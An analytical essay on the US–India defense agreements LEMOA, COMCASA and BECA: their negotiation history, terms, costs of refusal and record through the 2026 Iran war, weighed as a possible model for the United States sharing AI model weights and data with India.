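# The US–India defense agreements LEMOA, COMCASA and BECA as a model for sharing sensitive AI

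## What are the foundational agreements, and why are they raised for AI?

The foundational agreements are standard documents that the United States signs with defense partners so that its forces may lawfully exchange supplies, data or secure equipment with them. India signed one in 2002 and, after more than a decade of hesitation, three more between 2016 and 2020: LEMOA on logistics, COMCASA on secure communications and BECA on maps and other geospatial data. The two countries also signed an annex on industrial security in 2019. Together, these documents set the terms on which India receives American military technology that Washington would otherwise withhold, so they are an obvious precedent for how the United States might share advanced AI with India.

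### Five documents in eighteen years

GSOMIA, the General Security of Military Information Agreement, came first. The two countries' defense ministers, George Fernandes and Donald Rumsfeld, signed it on January 17, 2002. According to Rediff (2021), it sets the standards for protecting classified information that the Pentagon shares with India's defense ministry, or that American firms share with India's state-owned defense companies. The United States has also signed agreements of the same name with other partners.

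India and the United States next signed LEMOA, the Logistics Exchange Memorandum of Agreement, on August 29, 2016. It sets the terms on which each country's forces can get fuel, food, spare parts, repairs and similar support from the other. LEMOA is based on the standard Logistics Support Agreement, also called an Acquisition and Cross-Servicing Agreement (ACSA). *The U.S.-India Defense Relationship*, a legal study by Rosen and Jackson (2017) from the American research organization CNA, reports that the United States had signed such agreements with 88 countries, including Pakistan, by January 2015. LEMOA entered into force almost ten months after it was signed, on June 20, 2017, according to *Executive Agreements Database, Statement Concerning the Logistics Exchange Memorandum Of Agreement*, by the American law professors Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith.

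The United States and India signed COMCASA, the Communications Compatibility and Security Agreement, in September 2018 at the first "2+2" meeting of their foreign and defense ministers. It lets the United States supply India with encrypted communications equipment, including the secure radios and data links that American-built aircraft normally carry. COMCASA is based on the Communications and Information Security Memorandum of Agreement (CISMOA), and *Customised Defence Agreements* (Paul, 2025, *Journal of Defence Studies*) describes it as an India-specific version, renamed accordingly.

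The Industrial Security Annex (ISA) covered India's private companies, which GSOMIA had left out. Bana's *Indo-US 2+2 meeting and BECA* dates it to December 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *India-U.S.: Major Arms Transfers and Military Exercises* (2026) calls it an "Annex", while *India-US Bilateral Relations* (2025), from India's Ministry of External Affairs, calls it the "Industrial Security Agreement".

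India and the United States signed the last of the agreements, BECA (the Basic Exchange and Cooperation Agreement), on October 27, 2020, at the third 2+2 meeting. It covers maps, nautical and aeronautical charts, imagery, and measurements of the earth's shape, gravity and magnetism. India kept the standard American title this time. Rosen and Jackson found US agreements of this type, or similar ones on mapping data, with 57 countries.

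All of these agreements support interoperability, the ability of two armed forces to work together, such as by talking over the same protected channel, seeing the same picture of the battlefield, and refueling from each other's stocks. When the Indian navy bought P-8I patrol aircraft from Boeing, before COMCASA existed, the aircraft came without the American secure voice and data links. Their crews therefore could not join secure voice networks or share a common tactical picture in exercises with US forces.

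### Texts that neither government has published

The text of GSOMIA is public, on pages 269 to 285 of a treaty volume (United Nations, *No. 51120. United States of America and India*, 2020), but the texts of LEMOA, COMCASA and BECA are not. Manohar Parrikar, the defense minister who signed LEMOA, told reporters at the time that he wanted to "get this logistic agreement in the public domain properly", as NDTV reported, because people were confusing it with a deal on military bases. Four years later Bana, writing in the *National Herald*, a newspaper close to the opposition Congress party, was still complaining that the agreements were "non-public documents". He blamed the Modi government for the secrecy but cited no evidence, so it remains unclear who asked for it.

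Without the texts, a claim about what a particular clause provides can rest on an official's description, the published text of a similar agreement with another country, a US statute, or inference. Some of these are much stronger evidence than others. Official descriptions are reliable on purpose and scope but tend to leave out the conditions. A statute is stronger evidence because it binds the American side whatever the agreement's terms, but it sets only minimum requirements.

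Sister agreements with other countries are the evidence that needs the most care. Rosen and Jackson worked out the probable content of COMCASA and BECA from South Korea's 2008 CISMOA and 2010 BECA, and Business Standard's *India-US communication pact faces uphill climb* drew on the same CISMOA in September 2016. But South Korea, unlike India, is a treaty ally that hosts American troops. One senior Pentagon official told the newspaper that the intrusiveness of the standard draft had surprised even the Americans presenting it in Delhi. The Korean texts are therefore good evidence of where the negotiation began, but India's final text probably differs from them, and probably in the places that matter most.

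### Why Washington needs a signature

Most countries can lend a friendly navy spare parts without involving lawyers. The United States cannot, because of its constitution more than its attitude to India. Rosen and Jackson explain the rules at length. They are well placed to explain American law, since Rosen negotiated mapping agreements for the Department of the Navy and their CNA study was done under a federal government contract. The same background makes them advocates of a kind on Indian worries, which they mostly find overblown.

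Congress controls public money and property, so a military officer may spend or hand over either only where a statute permits it. Suppose the captain of an American destroyer, with no agreement in place, gives an Indian frigate spare parts in exchange for provisions. Giving the parts would probably breach the Arms Export Control Act, the main US law on selling and transferring weapons. Accepting the provisions would separately violate budget law, because an agency that accepts goods or money from outside adds to the funds Congress chose to give it. Depending on the violation, the captain could face criminal liability. There are narrow exceptions for wartime and imminent humanitarian disasters.

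An agreement under the right statute cures both problems. The ACSA law, for instance, allows the Pentagon to credit what a foreign force pays to the account that bore the cost. Rosen and Jackson set out the authority that typically stands behind each type of agreement:

| Standard US text | India's version | US statute | Who negotiates for Washington | Who then uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSA | LEMOA | 10 U.S.C. 2341–2350 | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Combatant commands (the regional military headquarters) and other Pentagon bodies |
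| CISMOA | COMCASA | 10 U.S.C. 2350f for communications supplies and services; 10 U.S.C. 421 for encryption support | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who delegates to the combatant commands | Combatant commands |
| BECA | BECA | 10 U.S.C. 454 | The Pentagon's mapping agency | The mapping agency and the military mapping and weather services |

For LEMOA the database entry of Hathaway and her colleagues cites 10 U.S.C. 2342, which falls inside the range that Rosen and Jackson give.

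Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act, titled *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles* in the U.S. Code, applies more generally than these statutes. It bars the US government from selling or leasing a defense article or service to a country unless the President finds that doing so will strengthen American security and promote world peace. The recipient must also agree not to pass the article to anyone outside its own government, or use it for any purpose other than the one it was provided for, without the President's prior consent. And it must agree to guard the article with "substantially the same degree of security protection" as the United States would give it.

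If a country substantially violates these promises through misuse, unauthorized transfer or poor security, the President must report to Congress, and the country can lose American credits for arms purchases. For misuse, it can lose cash sales as well. It stays ineligible until the President determines that the violation has ended and receives assurances that it will not recur. Every agreement since November 1999 to sell or lease an item on the US Munitions List must also preserve the US government's right to verify credible reports of misuse. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith's *Executive Agreements Database, Statement Regarding Agreement Between The United States and India* lists Section 3 among GSOMIA's legal foundations.

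The three later agreements appear to permit exchanges without promising any. Rosen and Jackson reviewed other countries' versions, which almost always state that they mandate no specific transaction and that each exchange needs mutual consent. CISMOAs are somewhat more prescriptive, with detailed annexes that the parties can include or leave out. This assumes that India's versions follow the same pattern, though Indian officials do describe LEMOA in similar terms, as a "facilitating" agreement. The American side still decides case by case what to share. DSCU's *Introduction to Security Cooperation*, a training manual for US defense officials, gives the two considerations officials must weigh: whether access serves American interests, and whether the recipient can and will protect what it gets.

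### From encryption and maps to model weights

Both considerations apply equally to AI, but the thing to protect is different. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces through training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model predicts its training material well. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but copying the finished weights takes only a storage drive or a network connection. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer and can usually retrain it to remove any restrictions the developer built in. Developers publish the weights of some models for anyone to download, so the difficulty concerns the ones they keep closed. Many users never need the weights because they have hosted access, which means they send requests to a service and the operator keeps the file.

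Training data and research know-how may be as sensitive as the weights. Training data is the text, images, sensor recordings or other material from which a model learns. A military's own data, such as sonar recordings of submarines, may reveal what its sensors can detect. Research know-how is the knowledge of how to train a capable model efficiently, including which methods work, in what order and at what scale, and which expensive attempts failed. Much of it is in engineers' heads, so inspectors cannot count it.

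Governments consider sharing sensitive AI with partners partly because forces that fight together may want to use the same software on the same sensor feeds. A partner can also contribute data, engineers, electricity and money to a project too expensive for one country to run alone. If Washington turns a partner away, that partner may buy from a rival or build its own system outside any shared rules. But each additional holder of a closed model is another place from which someone can steal it.

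India is the hard case because it has much to offer but is not a treaty ally. Its governments follow a policy of strategic autonomy, avoiding commitments that would tie India's foreign or military choices to another power. Rosen and Jackson trace this policy to India's non-alignment in the Cold War. According to CLAWS, an Indian army think tank, India deliberately keeps its defense and energy ties with Russia and its seat in groupings such as BRICS while signing foundational agreements with Washington. Since 2008 India has bought about 59 percent of its imported weapons, by value, from Russia and 10 percent from the United States, although the Congressional Research Service puts the Russian share at 40 percent for 2021 to 2025. American officials have long worried that such ties might put their technology at risk. Paul recalls that talks on selling India the F-5G fighter stopped in 1981 partly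 because Washington feared that sensitive information about the plane's engines would leak to the Soviet Union.

US law similarly treats India less favorably than several other US partners. Section 3 applies lighter rules to some retransfers to NATO members, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand, and Congress also has less time to review many other transfers to them. India is not on the list. Washington named India a "Major Defense Partner" in 2016, which gives it certain privileges in defense trade, but bills in the 2023–2024 Congress to improve its eligibility for arms sales did not become law.

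The United States and India have put AI on their defense agenda. Their national security advisers launched an Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology in January 2023, with AI among its fields. In October 2025 the defense ministers signed a new ten-year framework, and the U.S. Department of War's *Framework for the U.S.-India Major Defense Partnership* (2025) lists collaboration on AI and on teams of humans and machines, alongside secure communications, geospatial exchange and stronger protection of classified information. Apart from AI, this list is close to what COMCASA, BECA and GSOMIA already cover. An industry alliance for jointly developing and producing autonomous defense systems followed in February 2026. These official plans are fairly general. The fact sheet on the framework names no model, dataset or set of weights that either side would share, and no rules for protecting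 them.

Existing law does not settle the matter by itself either. The main prohibition in Section 3 concerns defense articles and services that the US government sells or leases, whereas private companies own the leading American models and sell access to them commercially. A foundational agreement for AI would therefore have to govern a technology whose most valuable form the Pentagon does not hold, which LEMOA, COMCASA and BECA never had to do. India eventually accepted American conditions on fuel, encryption and maps after refusing them for years, which raises the question of whether the agreements it signed show how to share AI.

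## Why did India resist for so long, and what changed?

India's politicians feared that signing would make their country look like America's military partner, and its armed forces doubted that better equipment was worth the conditions. The government that took office in 2014 worried less about how signing would look, but it too held out until the United States changed the names of two agreements and apparently some of the terms.

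### The negotiations up to 2014

GSOMIA alone took 15 years to negotiate, according to Rosen and Jackson, so the talks must have started around 1987. They succeeded once the wider relationship improved. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Indian officials scrambled for spare parts for Russian-built equipment and began looking for other suppliers. India then offered help after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and President Bush waived US sanctions over India's 1998 nuclear tests. The two countries signed GSOMIA four months after the attacks.

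Logistics was a more sensitive subject because it had already caused trouble for an Indian government. *Logistics Support Agreement* (Bishoyi, 2013) reports that Prime Minister Chandra Shekhar's government let American military aircraft refuel in Bombay in January 1991, during the Gulf War. The Congress party complained that this betrayed non-alignment, and the government withdrew permission the next month.

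The United States proposed the logistics agreement in June 2004, at a meeting of the two countries' Defence Policy Group. It was first called the "Access and Cross-Servicing Agreement" in India, but Indian politicians objected to the word "access", so it was renamed the Logistics Support Agreement (LSA). Talks on CISMOA, the standard version of the communications agreement, began in 2005. In March 2006 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to finalize the LSA as early as possible.

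The start of talks on BECA is harder to date. An Indian official told Defense News in 2020 that they had lasted more than a decade. *Proposed US Foundational Agreements Between US and India* (Sharma, 2016), by a retired Indian air marshal, dates discussion of all three proposals to "at least 2011", but the two countries were already deadlocked over BECA in May 2010.

Singh's government depended at first on the votes of left-wing parties that opposed close ties with Washington. In November 2007 Pranab Mukherjee, then foreign minister, told parliament that the LSA would not affect the independence of India's foreign policy. In another reply he said that it would not provide military facilities to American forces, or promise unqualified support for the United States in a war that India had not joined. The Left continued to oppose it, according to The Quint. Meanwhile, Indian officials kept telling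 the Americans that approval was near. In one US embassy cable, reproduced by Colombo Telegraph, Foreign Secretary Shivshankar Menon suggested that final approval might come relatively soon. The Hindu found five years of such assurances in other leaked cables.

The defense minister, A. K. Antony, was more direct in 2010. When his American counterpart, Robert Gates, urged him in January to sign, Antony said India was unsure what it would gain. Gates conceded that the Americans had not explained the benefits well enough. Shukla's *US high-tech arms to India stumble on safeguards* reported that in May the two sides quietly dropped CISMOA and BECA from the agenda of the group that coordinates arms transfers. In Washington in September, Antony told Gates that India would sign none of the three, according to Indian defense ministry sources quoted in Shukla's *No defence agreements during Obama's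 visit*. The refusal was apparently never formal, since Bishoyi still described the LSA in early 2013 as awaiting clearance by the cabinet's security committee.

ThePrint's *The 3 foundational agreements with US* blames the Left parties for the delay. This can only be part of the explanation, because the Left withdrew its support in July 2008 over Singh's nuclear deal with Washington, and Antony was still refusing two years later. He told *The Week* in 2016 that "we did not want to be seen as a military partner of the US" and wanted to keep India's strategic autonomy. According to Dubey's *American embrace*, he also said that the logistics agreement would antagonize old friends such as Russia.

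C. Raja Mohan, an Indian foreign policy analyst who favored signing, blames India's resistance on Antony and a prime minister unwilling to overrule him. In *India-U.S. Defense Partnership* (2016), he adds that the government began rejecting LSA drafts that its own defense ministry had written and Washington was ready to accept. He cites no document for this. If he is right, the wording of the LSA was no longer the obstacle. This fits Bishoyi's finding that the government had not clearly objected to any particular provision.

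### The objections and the replies

The most common objection was that India would lose its strategic autonomy and end up hosting American bases in all but name. In 2010 People's Democracy, the newspaper of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), argued that the LSA "virtually amounts to a military alliance". When India signed LEMOA in 2016, Deccan Herald quoted a party's warning that refueling and repairing American ships and aircraft would require US personnel to be on Indian soil regularly.

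Rosen and Jackson reply that the agreements allow exchanges but do not require them, and that the United States negotiates bases separately, as it did with the Philippines in 2014. They also point to members of the Non-Aligned Movement that signed similar agreements without apparent damage to their sovereignty. South Africa signed a GSOMIA in 1998, a logistics agreement in 2001 and a BECA in 2013. Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore also have logistics agreements.

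I think this reply is convincing about bases and alliances, which need commitments that a logistics agreement does not contain. It is less convincing about autonomy in the looser sense that worried Antony. Rosen and Jackson accept that Washington may ask to use an Indian port or airfield, and answer that India could refuse. But a government that depends on American equipment may find it harder to refuse, even if the agreement allows it.

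Critics also argued that the benefits would go mainly to the United States, whose forces operate around the Indian Ocean while Indian forces rarely operate near America. Bishoyi answers that the United States already had logistics agreements across the region, so India's refusal hardly hampered it. India's objections had delayed one of these, with Sri Lanka, for years, until 2007. India's navy, meanwhile, was expanding its reach and would need supplies far from home. Bishoyi also estimates that India would save around $20 million for each exercise its forces attended in the United States, though much of this would be a saving in cash only, since India would owe supplies or services in return.

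These replies work better for logistics than for communications. A senior Indian air force officer told Shukla that the Americans were keen to operate with India but that "we see no benefits in being interoperable with them". Rosen and Jackson list many uses for interoperability, such as joint submarine hunting and faster disaster relief. But interoperability only helps a country that wants to do these things alongside American forces, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

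Some Indian commentators suspected that the agreements were meant to sell American weapons. Rosen and Jackson find this "less credible" because none of the agreements requires India to buy anything, although they accept that closer cooperation could lead to more sales. India's earlier purchases support their view, since it had contracted for $14–15 billion of American weapons by 2016, before any of the agreements took effect.

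A related worry was what would happen after India bought American arms. Washington had cut off arms supplies to India during its wars with Pakistan in 1965 and 1971, and imposed sanctions after India's nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998. The journalist Siddharth Varadarajan argued in 2010 that restrictions on use and modification would leave India dependent on Washington for parts and upgrades. An air force that already flies American aircraft cannot easily change supplier, so Rosen and Jackson's reply that India is free not to buy American does little to answer this worry.

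Inspections caused friction even over the prime minister's aircraft. According to a leaked US cable from May 2008, described by Varadarajan (2011), an Indian official complained that the monitoring terms for the missile protection system on the new Boeing jet were "intrusive". US officials later told Business Standard that India had "no qualms" about signing strict safeguards for that jet, and asked why soldiers deserved less protection. The cable seems to contradict the claim of "no qualms", but India did sign, so it could accept strict conditions when it wanted the equipment badly enough. In 2009 it also accepted a general arrangement on end-use monitoring, the checks that a supplier makes on exported equipment, after talks that reportedly kept American inspectors off its bases.

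Rosen and Jackson reply that US law requires such monitoring and that Washington cannot waive it. This explains why the Americans insist on inspections but does not make them less intrusive. The 2009 compromise suggests that there was room to negotiate where and how the checks would happen.

The Indian Army raised the most specific objection in 2018, shortly before India signed COMCASA. ThePrint reported on an army note to the government that included two questions India had put to the Americans. The first was whether the United States could listen to or read the Indian military's encrypted communications if India signed. The Americans said they could, but that doing so was not their policy. The second was whether the information could reach others, notably Pakistan. The Americans said they had adequate firewalls.

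Rosen and Jackson had considered the same fear a year earlier. They argued that the United States can separate the data it exchanges with each country, so India and Pakistan would not see each other's information even if both used an American system. India could also stop transmitting when it did not want the Americans to know where its forces were. This is technically plausible, but their source for the separation is a conversation with a former US defense official. Separation would also only stop Pakistan from getting the data through a shared network, while the army was worried about what the Americans themselves could read and then choose to pass on. The Americans control the separation, so India needed a promise from them that it had some reason to believe.

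### What refusal cost

While India held out, Washington removed the most sensitive electronics from the aircraft it sold. India's first eight P-8Is, which cost $2.1 billion, came without secure voice equipment or the Link 11 and Link 16 data links. The Indian navy got older links instead, which an enemy could intercept, according to Business Standard. Secure links matter beyond exercises with Americans, because a P-8I crew that finds a submarine has to report the submarine's position to nearby ships and headquarters on shore.

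For the C-130J, a transport plane that India bought to land commandos on small airstrips, there is an item-by-item list. Livefist's *No CISMOA?*, a post on an Indian military blog, published it in October 2010. The Americans left out:

- a radio for secure contact with forces on the ground;
- the encryption unit for the transponder that identifies the aircraft as friendly;
- two devices for encrypting voice calls, which work on different radio frequencies;
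- the encrypted version of the satellite radio, for which they substituted a version without encryption.

Without protected communications, an enemy on the ground could impersonate a friendly team and lure a plane to the wrong airstrip. India fitted commercial radios, which Business Standard describes as less secure and more expensive. According to Rosen and Jackson, not having BECA also limited which navigation and flight management systems India could buy for its C-130Js, P-8Is and C-17 transports.

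India's air force chief, P. V. Naik, said in 2010 that the missing agreements would make no "substantial difference" to the force's capabilities. P. K. Ghosh, a retired naval officer whom Rosen and Jackson cite, argued that India was better off with its own encryption than with American codes. American officials were not wholly consistent about how much India needed the agreements. According to Livefist, Admiral Bob Willard, then head of US Pacific Command, had said in Delhi that India could get a lot of advanced communications technology without CISMOA.

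Resisting the agreements probably did India real but tolerable harm. India had the aircraft, but it lost some security in its own communications and most of its ability to connect with American forces. The second loss mattered more as China's navy appeared more often in the Indian Ocean and India began to want that connection.

### What changed after 2014

The previous Indian government had refused to sign the LSA. Narendra Modi's government, elected in 2014, was also wary of it at first, according to SP's Land Forces, an Indian military magazine. By the end of 2014 it had asked the Pentagon for a "non-paper", an informal, non-binding document. Talks sped up after Defense Minister Manohar Parrikar visited the United States in December 2015 and, as The Quint reported, asked for "fresh proposals" that dealt with India's concerns. A US legal team then came to Delhi to answer questions. The two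 countries announced an agreement in principle on LEMOA in April 2016 and signed it in August, after 12 years of discussions according to AINonline's *India Signs Defense Logistics Pact with U.S* (2016). They signed COMCASA two years later and BECA two years after that.

The change of government made a deal possible but does not by itself explain the timing. Several writers also point to China. Mohan says that Singh's government had justified its caution as a way to avoid upsetting Beijing, and that Modi saw how little India had gained from this. China continued to support Pakistan and did not back India's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports. Dubey describes Chinese submarines operating near Indian waters as the backdrop to LEMOA. Both writers follow Indian policy closely and their interpretations are reasonable, but neither cites an official who gave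 China as the reason for signing.

India signed BECA four months after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly clash in the Galwan valley, on their disputed border, in June 2020. Defense News mentions the border standoff as background to the meeting where the agreement was signed, but the Indian official it quotes justified BECA on the grounds that it would improve navigation aids and make missiles and drones more accurate. The clash may well have sped up the agreement, and it must have made geospatial data on the border look more valuable. But Parrikar had already said in 2016 that India would move on to the other agreements after LEMOA, so India was moving toward BECA before the clash.

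The bargaining over names is better documented. Washington agreed to India's request to call India's version of CISMOA "COMCASA", to distinguish it from agreements with American allies such as South Korea and Japan. The LSA became LEMOA for the same reason. In April 2016 the two governments also started calling the documents "facilitating" agreements instead of "foundational" ones. The different names were useful in themselves to an Indian government accused of joining an alliance.

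It is less clear how much the content changed. SP's Land Forces says that the Americans amended the logistics text to address fears of unlimited access and bases. The Daily Star's *Turning a new leaf in Indo-US relations* describes LEMOA as unique because each side can decide case by case whether to help. But in 2013 Bishoyi had already described the right to decline any request as a feature of the standard agreement, so India may only have won a clearer statement of a right it would have had anyway. According to ThePrint, LEMOA must be renewed after ten years, which gives a future Indian government a date to reconsider it. The Left dismissed LEMOA as "just another name" for the LSA.

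With COMCASA, the content probably mattered more. The standard text gave American personnel access to bases and control over the installation of equipment, and Sharma, who supported signing, advised India to adapt the clauses instead of copying other countries' agreements. In September 2016 Business Standard reported that the Pentagon had repeatedly asked India which clauses it objected to, but India had not answered, apparently because its defense ministry had not decided. Before signing two years later, India obtained specific assurances about access to equipment and the disclosure of its data. Sharma had expected BECA to be easier than COMCASA and had suggested signing it second, but India left it until last, and by then no longer asked for a new name.

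## What does LEMOA allow, and how did it fare in the 2026 Iran war?

LEMOA is mostly a system for settling bills between the US and Indian militaries. Once both governments have agreed to an activity, each military can draw supplies for it from the other and pay later. The 2026 US war with Iran revived an old Indian fear that such an agreement would pull the country into other countries' wars. No good evidence has emerged that American forces attacked from Indian ports or asked to launch strikes from Indian territory. But a US submarine sank an Iranian frigate that was returning home from an exercise India had hosted, and LEMOA gave India no say over the attack.

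### From request to repayment

The most detailed public description of LEMOA is the Indian government's statement at signing, which Business Standard reprinted in *India and the United States Sign the Logistics Exchange Memorandum of Agreement* (2016).

Both governments must approve an activity before their forces can use LEMOA for it. According to the statement, the forces may use the agreement routinely during authorized port visits, joint exercises, joint training, and humanitarian assistance and disaster relief. Any other use needs both sides' prior consent, case by case, and must be consistent with each country's laws and policies.

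Khurana (2016), a captain who ran the National Maritime Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, calls LEMOA a "tier-two" agreement in *Indo-US Logistics Agreement LEMOA*, meaning that it applies only after India has approved something else. In his examples, LEMOA applies every time the annual Malabar naval exercise takes place because India has already approved the exercise. If Washington instead proposed a joint operation against a terrorist group in a neighboring country, India could decline and would not have to provide fuel or port services for it.

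Accounts differ on whether India must approve each case of support within the four routine activities. Parrikar and his American counterpart, Ash Carter, said at the signing that each case would need individual clearance, according to The Hindu. Under the Indian statement, only activities outside the four need case-by-case consent. Both may be true in practice, since a foreign warship needs permission to enter an Indian port anyway, and that permission may also cover its fuel. The difference matters little for sovereignty, because in both accounts India decides before it supplies anything.

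The visiting force then asks for what it needs. The Indian statement lists food, water, lodging, transport, fuel, lubricants, clothing, medical care, storage, training, spare parts, repairs, calibration, and communication and port services. Before LEMOA, if an American destroyer needed fuel during Malabar, the Americans would have paid India for that delivery separately and in cash, as Khurana describes. Carter explained that a unit without such an agreement cannot buy fuel unless it can pay directly and immediately. Under LEMOA, the two sides agree on the value of the fuel and how the Americans will repay it.

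The Americans can repay India in cash or with a similar quantity of fuel later, which officials call replacement in kind. They can also provide something different of equal value, such as repairs to an Indian ship at an American base. Both sides record what they supply, and at the end of the year whichever has taken more pays the difference. If India supplied $600,000 of fuel over a year and its ships took $450,000 of supplies from the Americans, Washington would owe $150,000.

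LEMOA took about two years to put fully into practice. The two navies tried it out in July 2017, when an Indian tanker connected with a US destroyer in the Bay of Bengal during the Malabar exercise, according to ThePrint's *Quietly, India and US operationalise new military logistics sharing pact* (2017). Their armies used parts of it that September at Yudh Abhyas, an annual exercise held that year in the United States. But India did not send Washington its standard operating procedures, the detailed instructions for each side's staff, until mid-2018. An Indian official then called LEMOA "fully operational", in a press report reposted in Chinmaya IAS's *The pact gives both countries access to designated military facilities*. Chinmaya IAS, a coaching site for India's civil service exam, is a weak source, but the sequence is plausible and fits the slow start that ThePrint described.

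### What LEMOA leaves out

The Indian statement confirms that LEMOA creates no bases and does not oblige either country to take part in joint activities. Tellis (2016) also wrote that it is not an alliance in *Not a Military Alliance Pact*, a commentary for the American think tank Carnegie Endowment.

It is less clear whether LEMOA rules out support for a war. The Quint reported that, before India signed, unnamed officials told the press India would not help in a war against its friends. Parrikar later said in an interview published by The Quint that the agreement "does not involve any war exchanges, or manpower coming on our bases". NDTV's *US Seeking Nod To Use Indian Territory For Iran Strikes?*, from March 2026, goes further and states that LEMOA does not permit either side to carry out offensive operations from the other's territory.

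These statements probably describe Indian policy rather than a clause in the agreement. The 2016 statement lists no forbidden operations, and it lets both governments agree on support for "any other cooperative efforts". LEMOA would therefore probably allow India to refuel American bombers if its current government, or a later one, decided to.

Many American logistics agreements prohibit the exchange of weapons and other combat equipment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), and India's published list of supplies includes no ammunition. Khurana nevertheless thought visiting forces might ask to restock ammunition, missiles and torpedoes as India bought more American arms. LEMOA could then resemble the mutual use of bases. No public record shows that this has happened.

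The official descriptions of LEMOA also mention no duty to guard secrets or limit the use of data, even though they include "communication services" among the things one force can supply to another. This is the main reason LEMOA is a poor direct precedent for AI. A ship burns the fuel it receives, so the supplier usually needs control only over the next delivery, but someone who receives a dataset or model weights still has them after the supplier refuses the next request.

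### The record: a refueling stop and five ship repairs

The best-known American use of Indian facilities under LEMOA's general logic came in 2020, during the standoff after the Galwan clash, when India let a US Navy P-8 patrol aircraft refuel in the Andaman Islands, according to Paul. The islands host a joint command of India's three armed services and lie near the Strait of Malacca, through which much of China's trade passes. Paul reports that the United States had wanted regular use of the airfields there, but India refused because it did not want to expose such a location to foreign forces. It approved this refueling as a single case and remained willing to consider others. This looks like the case-by-case consent rule working as India described it, though neither government has published the paperwork for the flight.

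Ship repair has been the more regular activity. All five repairs took place at the Indian company Larsen & Toubro's (L&T) shipyard in Kattupalli, near Chennai. The vessels belong to the Military Sealift Command, which carries supplies for the US military and runs support ships.

| US vessel | Repair at Kattupalli | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Drew | August 2022 | Before the repair agreement with L&T |
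| Matthew Perry | March 2023 | Before the repair agreement with L&T |
| Salvor | July 2023 | First under the repair agreement, according to the US consulate |
| Charles Drew | December 2024 | Repair agreement in force |
| Wally Schirra | Arrived November 20, 2026 | Repair agreement, according to India's foreign ministry |

Paul writes that the US Navy signed its repair agreements with Indian yards "under the LEMOA", but other evidence suggests that the repair agreements are separate from it. India's foreign ministry attributed the latest repair to the Master Ship Repair Agreement (MSRA) and did not mention LEMOA, according to ETV Bharat's *US Navy Warship Arrives At Kattupalli Shipyard Near Chennai For Repairs* (2026). The MSRA is a five-year agreement between the US Navy and L&T, whereas LEMOA is between two governments' armed forces. Hindustan Times' *US navy ship docked for repair in Tamil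 Nadu* explains that the US Navy vets and approves a shipyard in advance, and the yard can then bid for repair contracts across the US Seventh Fleet's region. These are ordinary commercial contracts rather than entries in a shared military account.

The first two repairs did not need an MSRA either. They followed the 2+2 meeting of April 2022, where both sides agreed to explore using Indian yards, according to The Hindu's *In the second such instance, U.S. Navy ship arrives at L&T shipyard* (2023). The repairs are not good evidence of how LEMOA itself performs, though the confusion is understandable because LEMOA's list of services includes repair and maintenance. The agreement may well help in small ways, for example if the Indian navy supplies a visiting ship with fuel.

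Sources also disagree about when L&T signed. The Indian foreign ministry gives April 2023, while the US consulate in Chennai gave June. The Maritime Executive's *White House Formalizes Naval Ship Repair Deal With India's L&T* reported that the signing coincided with Prime Minister Modi's visit to Washington that month. Perhaps the company signed in April and the governments announced it in June. Two state-owned yards, Cochin Shipyard and Mazagon Dock in Mumbai, have since signed similar agreements.

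Nearly two years passed between the fourth repair and the fifth. The Wally Schirra was the first ship to arrive under a revised Indian procedure for crew entry and exit, which the foreign, home and defense ministries and the immigration bureau settled together. The foreign ministry did not say that the old procedure caused the gap, but the effort to revise it suggests that getting foreign crews in and out had been a nuisance.

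The rules for these visits are closer to what an AI agreement would need than anything in LEMOA's published terms. Business Standard's *Trump fallout on India-US defence ties*, an opinion article from July 2026, says that for each ship the American side must declare in advance the equipment and spare parts it will import and the people it will send, and must remove them all afterwards. The article argues that this limits foreign access to sensitive naval sites but will still give the United States useful information about India's maritime capabilities.

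### The sinking of the Dena

When the United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026, three Iranian naval ships were in the Indian Ocean. One of them, the frigate Dena, had just taken part in MILAN, a multinational exercise that India hosts. *The Fate of the Iranian Navy in the Indian Ocean* (Bradford, 2026), a commentary from a research school in Singapore, gives the most careful account of what followed.

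Iran asked India to let all three ships into its ports, and India agreed on March 1. On March 4 the American submarine USS Charlotte torpedoed the frigate Dena in Sri Lanka's exclusive economic zone, the waters beyond its territorial sea where it controls fishing and other resources. The Dena was about 20 nautical miles from the Sri Lankan coast, according to *US strike on Iranian warship tests India's neutrality* (Krishnan, 2026). Sri Lankan rescuers saved 32 people and recovered 87 bodies. One of the other ships, the Lavan, reached the Indian port of Kochi the same day, and Sri Lanka took in the third.

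The US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, confirmed the torpedo attack, and India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told parliament about the Iranian request. Why the Dena did not go to India remains unclear, as The Maritime Executive's *India Offered Refuge to Iranian Frigate Before U.S. Navy Sank It* (2026) noted. Bradford mentions unverified reports that its captain declined an Indian offer of refuge, and that the ship asked Sri Lanka for internment and got no positive reply. Neither report matches the official accounts.

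Douglas Macgregor, a retired US colonel, said on the American channel One America News Network that the US Navy was having to "fall back on India and Indian ports". He also believed the navy might have used an Indian port to attack the Dena. India's foreign ministry called the claim about the ports "fake and false" (Ahmad 2026, *India Denies US Navy Port Access Claims Amidst Iran Conflict*). India would have reason to deny this even if it were true, but Macgregor offered no evidence beyond "that is what the navy says". Kanwal Sibal, a former Indian foreign secretary who criticized the sinking, also believed India had not hosted American warships.

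Later in March, a rumor spread on social media that Washington had asked, under LEMOA, to bomb Iran from western India. NDTV reported that the foreign ministry called the claim baseless. Since India denied receiving a request rather than refusing one, LEMOA's consent rule did not face a public test. Washington did ask to use British bases, and London agreed to operations against missile sites threatening ships in the Strait of Hormuz. No logistics agreement commits a government in advance to granting such permission, which is a decision about joining a military operation.

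Brahma Chellaney, an Indian strategic analyst, made the allegation that matters most for sharing AI. He said that India and the United States share sensitive maritime data under COMCASA and LEMOA. Without claiming to know that the submarine had used shared data to find the Dena, he argued that doing so would be "a foundational breach of the defence partnership".

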